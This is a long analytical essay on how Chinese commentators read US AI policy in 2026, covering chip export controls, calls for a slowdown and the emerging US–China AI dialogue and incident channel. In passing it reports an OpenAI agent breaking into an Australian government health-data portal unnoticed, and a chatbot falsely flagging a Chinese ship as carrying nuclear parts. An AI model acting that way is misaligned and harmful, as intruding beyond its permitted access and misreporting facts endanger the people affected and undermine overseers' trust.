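On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on leading AI laboratories to slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Chinese commentators then had to explain why three bitter competitors wanted the same thing.

State media were the most suspicious. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted experts who thought that both the companies and the politicians who disagreed with them wanted to contain China. One of them, Zhou Mi, who works at a trade research institute, complained that Americans always assume "other countries will do to them what they would do to others". He was in effect accusing them of mirror imaging.

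Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下"鸿门宴"* (2026) examines each company's finances. The commentator Li Yuhua thought Anthropic wanted its own safety methods to become the industry standard, OpenAI needed relief from the cost of building data centres, and Musk wanted time to catch up. He called a joint slowdown a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have a guest killed. In his view, China would have to accept American rules or take the blame for refusing.

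Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times and a well-known nationalist, disagreed about the fear. Hu (2026) wrote that Amodei was responding to a problem he could not solve, because AI was showing signs of betraying people, rather than to a sudden sense of responsibility. Hu also believed that American elites wanted to leave China far behind.

Huang Jingyang (2026), who teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, gave a more careful account in an interview with the magazine 文化纵横. He said that Amodei and Altman had long believed AI could escape human control, and believed people like themselves should therefore control it. In his view, commercial motives did not rule out sincere fear, and letting outside inspectors into the training process, as Amodei proposed, would restrict Anthropic too. But Huang added that outsiders could not check what the company had found.

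Hu and Huang were writing for Chinese readers, so they had little reason to flatter American companies. Their example shows that Chinese people can publicly argue that the fear is real. Whether any leader agrees is unknown, but the *Qiushi* essay on human survival hints that some may. In it, 青原 presented loss of control as a real danger, and someone who believes that has less reason to think Americans invented it. The essay also said that falling trust between major powers was holding up joint risk assessment.

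Chinese technical experts are probably the best judges of whether the American warnings are plausible. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied a network of Chinese institutions that launched that February and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. But China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions against assuming that Chinese and Western experts mean the same thing by "safety". An engineer who shares Amodei's worries might still think Washington is using them against China.

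### The chip controls

American chip policy is the best test of the containment reading. Washington had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies. On 16 September, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that this was no longer enough and that, for advanced chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them.

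A country can increase its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down, and export controls mainly slow the rival. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, describes the October 2022 rules as designed to freeze China's advanced chip production and supercomputing. Gregory Allen, an AI policy analyst, told Fortune (2022) that they were much tougher than anything Trump had imposed in his first term.

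US officials gave narrower reasons. CNAS (2023) says the rules were meant to limit chips and supercomputers that support China's defence and surveillance technology. According to the NZ Herald, Sullivan spoke of a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning that Washington would closely guard a few critical technologies and leave other trade alone.

Sullivan's later statements help explain how the policy could seem narrow to him and sweeping to Beijing. Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) reports that in October 2024 he repeated that he wanted to reduce risk without cutting economic ties, and that some experts heard a more moderate tone. But in a later essay for Foreign Affairs, Sullivan wrote that China had "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms". If so, Washington could not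 keep a chip from the Chinese army without also keeping it from Chinese hospitals and car makers. He could sincerely regard the controls as defensive, even though they affected China much as a deliberate effort to hold back its civilian AI would have.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history of the policy, traces part of it to people who feared AI itself. Some safety researchers saw computing power as a point where governments could stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022, attention shifted from misuse by anyone to China. If this history is right, fear of the technology and the wish to hold back China were mixed from the start. Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, also treat the motives as ambiguous.

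The policy then changed direction several times:

| Date | American action | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New thresholds that covered more chips | Tighter |
| December 2024 | More Chinese companies and more equipment on the lists | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Rules for chip exports worldwide | Withdrawn in May |
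| April 2025 | Ban on the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, for a 15% share of revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the more powerful H200, for 25% | Looser |
| March 2026 | Nvidia restarts H200 production for China while officials consider caps | Mixed |
| June 2026 | Brief limits on foreign access to two Anthropic models | Tighter, for all foreigners |

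In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained on CNBC why Washington was allowing Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. He said Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. The Financial Times reported the next month that some senior Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting, and that regulators had discouraged companies from buying the chip. This is one of the few reports of how Chinese leaders reacted to an American explanation.

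Suppose a Chinese analyst in 2022 thought Washington was equally likely to want to hold back China's whole economy or only its armed forces. If 90% of governments with the broad aim and 60% of those with the narrow one would have imposed the October controls, the analyst should have raised the chance of the broad aim from 50% to 60%. If 20% of governments with the broad aim and 40% of those with the narrow one would later sell H200s, the sales should then have lowered the estimate to 43%. But if the analyst believed Lutnick, and thought both kinds of government were equally likely to sell chips to keep China dependent, the estimate should have stayed at 60%. His explanation therefore made the loosening much weaker evidence of Washington's aims.

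### Is the safety talk a cover?

Amodei's own essay supports part of this charge. Guancha's *AI"踩不踩刹车"，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) accurately reports that he wanted any slowdown in the near term to protect the lead of the United States and its allies. He also called for tighter limits on chips and distillation. But he stated this motive openly, so his call for a slowdown does not look like a cover story. He seems to want both a slower race and an American lead.

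Another expert whom Qi quoted, Ma Jihua, predicted in an article of 16 September that "no company will actually slow down." Four days later OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The pause shows that the danger was real enough to stop work for a while, but not that the company would give up a lead for safety.

Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the executives' companies were buying more computing power and preparing to sell shares. That is a fair reason to doubt that the companies would slow down alone, but weaker evidence that the executives were lying about the danger, since they could fear a race and still not want to lose it.

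The limits of June 2026 on Anthropic's models are harder to explain as containment of China, because they applied to foreigners in general. A government concerned only with China would not have needed to cut off America's allies. Jacob Helberg, who had told Reuters in 2024 that China was racing to AGI and was by then a senior State Department official, said the limits were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). Science and Technology Daily saw them as an attempt to preserve American supremacy, and Washington may well have wanted to keep a powerful hacking tool to itself.

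### Who speaks for Washington?

Some Chinese writers have noticed that the American government disagrees with itself. Zhou Li mentions that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" while the armed forces were reportedly using AI to choose targets in Iran. He takes this as a sign of deep conflict over who controls the technology. The divisions go further:

| Part of Washington | Position in 2026 |
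|---|---|
| White House | Trump opposed a slowdown and wanted to stay ahead, but allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China |
| Treasury | Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable and stay ahead, and raised the idea of sanctions on Chinese AI companies |
| Commerce | Responsible for both the chip sales and the limits on Anthropic's models |
| Pentagon | Fell out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |
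| Congress | The House speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium, while members of both parties wanted tighter chip controls |
| Laboratories | Anthropic wanted a slower pace and tighter controls on China, and OpenAI supported slowing down |

Even the target of a measure can be unclear. In October 2026 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could help keep American laboratories in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A Chinese analyst would naturally assume that an American export control was aimed at China, but some officials might want it mainly to use against Anthropic.

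Hu and Liu (2026), in *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings*, report experts' view that Republicans and Democrats differ over methods but both aim to limit China's progress in advanced AI. They are right that nearly everyone in the table wants the United States to stay ahead. But American officials disagree about whether to do that by denying China chips or by selling them, and the difference matters a great deal to Beijing. Bonnie Jenkins, who oversaw arms control at the State Department under Biden, thinks Trump's chip sales contradict his talk of national security, and in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026) she accuses the administration of helping China catch up. Her complaint is evidence that Washington has not followed a single policy of containment.

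### Containment, misreading or a change of policy?

Containment is a fair description of American policy on advanced chips from October 2022 to early 2025. Officials wanted the largest possible lead, and their rules worked by slowing China down. The claim that Washington was trying to stop China's development altogether is an exaggeration, since most trade continued. But Sullivan himself called these technologies foundational, so Chinese officials had reason to doubt that the restrictions were narrow.

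The description was less accurate from mid-2025, when Trump began trading access to chips for money and other concessions. It became more accurate again by November 2026, when his administration tightened the rules. Chinese spokespeople used much the same language throughout, so their accuracy varied over the years without any sign that Beijing had reassessed American aims.

Beijing also has to judge why Washington wants to stay ahead. Most state media attribute this to a desire for hegemony, which would make the United States an exploitative state. But in Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*, Lü Xiang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said Washington was "in a state of panic" about Chinese AI. If he is right, the United States may be closer to a frightened security seeker, and Chinese reassurance might help.

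Even the state magazine Beijing Review has published a security-dilemma explanation. Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) argues that American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and that China's progress then persuades Washington to restrict it further. Qi Haotian, who wrote about military AI for the Tsinghua collection, thinks fear is only part of the problem, because both countries also want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. The American record fits his view best, because although Bessent and Sullivan both described real fears, Washington was trying to widen its lead as well as protect it.

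### An open rival and a closed one

Chinese analysts have far more to read than their American counterparts. Guancha summarised Amodei's essay within two days, and Li Yuhua's long study of the companies' motives appeared on Huxiu three days later. Americans trying to tell whether Beijing fears losing control of AI have had to study a single sentence in *Qiushi*.

Americans also say so much in public that it is easy to find support for almost any belief. Hu Xijin warned his readers that a former White House official had discussed striking Chinese data centres to stop China reaching AGI first. The official was by then working at a think tank, and even inside a government, discussing an option is different from choosing it. The Pentagon paper of July 1962, for example, listed an invasion of Cuba that never took place. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders pay attention to evidence that fits their own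 theories, and an open society gives foreign leaders more evidence to choose from.

The published Chinese readings are probably a skewed sample too. A scholar can write that American laboratories are sincerely afraid, as Huang did, but would find it much harder to publish an argument that American chip controls were justified. Chinese officials may hear a wider range of views in private, or a narrower one if their advisers are cautious. Outsiders can check what Chinese writers say about Washington against a large American record, but they can't tell which of those writers the leadership believes.

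Openness may also help least when a decision is close. In October 1962, Gromyko had plenty of public evidence about American opinion but missed what Kennedy's advisers were debating in secret. Today, a Chinese diplomat could follow every hearing in Congress and still not know what Trump would do about chips the next month, possibly because Trump had not decided.

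## Has cooperative language about AI changed what either government does?

Between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders or officials met at least six times to discuss the dangers of AI or to promise that people would stay in control of it. Both governments keep their deliberations secret, but outsiders can compare each promise with what the two governments did around the same time.

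### From Geneva to Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and how to govern it, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster, CCTV. On the same day, Biden announced that the tariff on Chinese semiconductors would double to 50%. The two governments held no second round of talks while he was president.

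In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both probably meant it, because even a hostile government would not want a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. For the same reason, the statement revealed almost nothing about either side's aims. Nobody could verify it either. Hines's Soviet witnesses disagreed about whether their own country had deployed Dead Hand, its automatic launch system. Just over two weeks after the Lima meeting, the United States tightened its chip export controls, and China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, to the United States.

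When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, but the Heritage Foundation (2026) judged in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* that strategic competition was unchanged and that Washington should test Chinese commitments. Both had little evidence to draw on. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that few details of the talks had been announced. By then Washington had briefly limited foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, and Beijing was forming AI partnerships with 28 other countries.

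### The September agreement

Chinese negotiators still came to New York on 20 September 2026, after the American distillation accusations of 8 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng spent eight hours there with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, according to Huxiu. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed that the two teams discussed AI. This was a small but visible change from July 2024, when Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

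Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Afterwards the two governments issued separate texts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
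| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing did not use the name in its own announcement, if it agreed to it at all. The difference would matter only if someone thought an "SI incident" had to involve a machine far more intelligent than people.

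More seriously, the White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Washington had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not agreed who would decide what counted as a serious threat, and that Beijing did not want Washington to decide alone. In its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the state-linked account 玉渊谭天 listed other things to settle in November, including how quickly each side must report, what it must share, and what happens if it says nothing.

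Accounts also differ on whether the channel exists yet. In late September, Huxiu described it as still a concept and noted that Beijing had not clearly said who would run the Chinese side. About a week later, CCTV broadcast former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd saying he understood it was already operating. On 10 November, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it.

The two governments also agreed on military contacts and planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026).

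### Would the channel prevent a false alarm?

In spring 2026, during the US–Iran conflict, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. According to Huxiu's summary of a CNN story based on four sources, aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

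Huxiu suggests that this near miss led to the channel, because CNN revealed the near miss two days before the New York talks. The timing is weak evidence because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks, and on 21 July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that they would take place before Xi's visit.

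The channel might not have stopped the boarding either. Until the senior analyst reread the report, the officers thought they had found a smuggler, so they had no reason to report an AI incident. If they had asked Beijing about the ship, they could not have relied on a denial, because Beijing would have issued one whether or not the ship was smuggling.

A government may also not know that it has an incident to report. CCTV reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026. OpenAI noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September.

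Suppose a similar agent entered a Chinese ministry's network, and Chinese officials thought an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would send a message calling it an accident after 80% of accidents and 30% of attacks. The message should raise the officials' estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 73%. If Washington had to include technical records, and could produce convincing ones after 80% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, the estimate should rise to 94%.

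With the first set of numbers, however, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to 22%. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect an attack, even if Washington was silent only because an American company hadn't noticed what its agent had done. A channel without fast reporting by companies could therefore cause a false alarm.

### Chip restrictions and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences.

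Five days later the Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions. Earlier rules had limited shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide companies based in China with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips.
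- They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with exceptions for some American companies.
- Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with this much computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Washington had domestic reasons to act then, including concern about chips being diverted to China and the prospect of close questioning by Congress. But in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Commerce Department attributed the rule to the Treasury, which leads the talks with China, and to the National Security Council. So Treasury Secretary Bessent was offering China cooperation on AI accidents while his department wrote rules to limit China's computing power.

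He saw no contradiction, because he treated accidents and competition as separate subjects. Greer had likewise kept chip controls off the agenda in September. Beijing called the new rule economic coercion but did not cancel the meeting. According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), Xi even welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

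The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise. In one, people would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much weaker because it would let a commander launch an operation and then leave AI to choose the targets.

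Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to always remain under human control and that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but it does not mention a military agreement. Xi may have agreed to something that Beijing preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have described a general remark as an agreement. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is safest to treat Bessent's claim as an American account of a private conversation.

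If both leaders did make the promise, it went well beyond the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also be harder to keep, because a commander might gain a few valuable seconds by letting AI choose targets, and an inspector who examined the weapon could not tell how its crew would use it in a war. Early in 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", and CCTV quotes him as saying they would win the race in military AI.

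### Has the dialogue met?

Officials discussed AI in New York in September, before the leaders formally established the dialogue. Beijing then announced another exchange for November, which Huxiu expected to take place in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, but their meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade and Taiwan, so it was too short for them to agree on what counts as an incident. Neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mentions a separate session of AI officials, so it is unclear whether the announced exchange took place in any form other than the leaders' meeting.

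Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters (via AsiaOne) expected them to address tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. The summit is unlikely to produce common rules for AI, because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern the technology.

The Trump administration has been open about these limits. Trump has dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that talks with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. China says it wants international rules, which could also help it catch up.

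The talks have produced meetings and a planned channel, but there is no public evidence that either government has given up a weapon, a restriction or a research programme because of them.

### The case for talking

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chow also quotes her as asking whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may persuade American hawks, but it would give a Chinese official who read it good reason to reveal as little as possible.

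Even guarded conversations can reveal something useful. If Chinese negotiators ask detailed questions about models escaping control, some of their colleagues probably worry about it, and American officials would have more evidence of that concern than one sentence in *Qiushi*. Meeting American commanders helped Marshal Akhromeev correct his view of the United States, though not until 1988.

Talks may also prevent misunderstandings that would benefit neither side. Even a government that wants to dominate AI does not want to fight over a chatbot's mistake about a cargo ship, so the two rivals can use an incident channel to exchange warnings without trusting each other's long-term aims. Khrushchev could likewise accept the 1963 test ban without trusting Kennedy. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts who saw no breakthrough in September still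 valued the new working groups for similar reasons.

The third argument is that talks strengthen cautious officials inside each government. A Chinese official who worries about AI accidents has more influence if the ministry must prepare for a meeting about them, and the same is true in Washington. Yuyuan Tantian found people in both countries more optimistic about cooperation than a few months earlier. The *Qiushi* warning also appeared just before the Shenzhen meeting, though perhaps only because the subject was convenient then. No public evidence shows that cautious officials in either capital have won an argument because of the talks.

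### The case against

Dodge and Hochberg, who call AI arms control a "disastrous mistake", think China would sign an agreement and then break it. On this view, talks could let China catch up while Washington negotiated, demand access to chips in return for continuing to talk, and ignore limits that American companies would have to obey. The last danger is the most serious because reporters, courts and Congress can expose an American company that breaks a public promise, while the Chinese government could hide a violation much more easily, as Moscow hid its violations of the Biological Weapons Convention.

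An offer to talk may also look like weakness. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They still expected Washington to tighten its controls, and thought this would only make Chinese companies more self-reliant. If China's leaders share this view, they may think they can get more by waiting. In Jervis's deterrence model, an exploitative state likewise reads a rival's conciliation as weakness.

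So far the talks have given China little to exploit, and they have not slowed American laboratories. Trump did allow H200 sales, but five months before the Beijing summit and in return for a share of the revenue. By the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese companies had less access to American chips than a week earlier. If China agreed to talks to win concessions on chips, the talks had not produced them by November.

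The danger would be real if the United States accepted limits it could not verify. Some Chinese commentators have the reverse worry, that American calls for a slowdown are a trap to keep China behind. Each side can therefore reject a proposal as a trick without knowing whether the other would have kept its word.

Low-risk, reversible steps such as an incident channel are much easier to defend than limits on development. A state that exploited them would gain little, and losing the channel would harm the other side far less than losing a lead in AI. But because so little is at stake, a rival's agreement to such steps is very little evidence of its intentions.

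### Do cooperative messages change public opinion?

Before ChatGPT existed, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how Americans responded to different messages about AI and China. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told everyone in their survey that leading analysts thought an AI arms race was beginning. They then assigned people at random to read one of three short news articles, or none:

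- The first urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The second warned that an arms race could increase the risk of catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages.

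Only the second article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. Hawking's appeal to common humanity, the closest of the three to cooperative framing, had little effect. Fear may persuade people better than fellow feeling does. But the articles also quoted different people, so the result could partly reflect what Americans thought of Musk and Hawking at the time.

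None of the articles clearly increased support for cooperation. On average, Americans weakly supported both building military AI and cooperating with China, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Many apparently saw no conflict between the two policies. Bessent took much the same position in November 2026, when he praised the military agreement and said American laboratories must keep their lead.

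The survey also asked about each country's AI research. Of those asked about the United States, 46% rated its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 52% of those asked about China. Zhang and Dafoe thought the United States was at least China's equal, and warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions.

Americans might respond differently today, after eight years of news about AI. Zhang and Dafoe planned a Chinese survey but surveyed only Americans. Later experiments by Casler and Groves and by Powers and Strange were not about AI, but they modestly support the finding that a friendly message alone changes little.

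A change in public opinion also does not necessarily change what a government does. Trump opposed a slowdown even after the heads of the leading American laboratories called for one, and Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections.

### What would count as a change?

Outsiders cannot know whether the talks have changed how Xi's or Trump's advisers think, or what would have happened without the talks. Washington might have written a harsher chip rule, or the same one, if it had not been preparing for a summit. If either military has quietly restricted what its AI may do, the other has no way to confirm it.

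Some future acts would be more informative than anything in the record so far:

| Subject | Would suggest that thinking had shifted | Would suggest exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A government reports an embarrassing accident that the other had not discovered | It asks for details of the other's failures and hides its own |
| Military AI | It cancels or changes a weapon so that a person must approve attacks, and lets foreigners watch it being tested | It signs a promise and secretly gives AI authority to start attacks |
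| Testing models | It delays a valuable model because of a danger that the other side found | It hands over old models and uses the other's test methods to build better cyberweapons |
| Limits on training | It accepts a count of its chips and keeps to the limit | It hides chips and trains in secret while the other slows down |
| Chip trade | Washington eases a rule in return for a Chinese limit it can check, and both keep the bargain | China diverts the chips to its army, or Washington takes the concession and restores the rule |

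Either government could do the things in the right-hand column. The act in the middle column of each row would set back an exploitative state more than a peaceful one, because the exploitative state would give up secrecy, time or a military advantage that it planned to use. One such act would not prove that a state is peaceful, since a government might delay a model only because the model did not work.

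A violation would not always prove exploitation. Chinese companies might hide chips from their own government, and an American laboratory might conceal an accident from Washington, much as some of Saddam's officials disobeyed him. Before calling a violation deliberate, investigators would need evidence that national leaders had ordered it or knowingly let it continue.

The incident channel may provide the first test of the agreement, because AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems and will probably do so again. If either government promptly reported an incident that embarrassed it, that would be good evidence that the agreement had changed that government's behaviour. But the public might never learn of the report, since both governments would have reasons to keep it secret.
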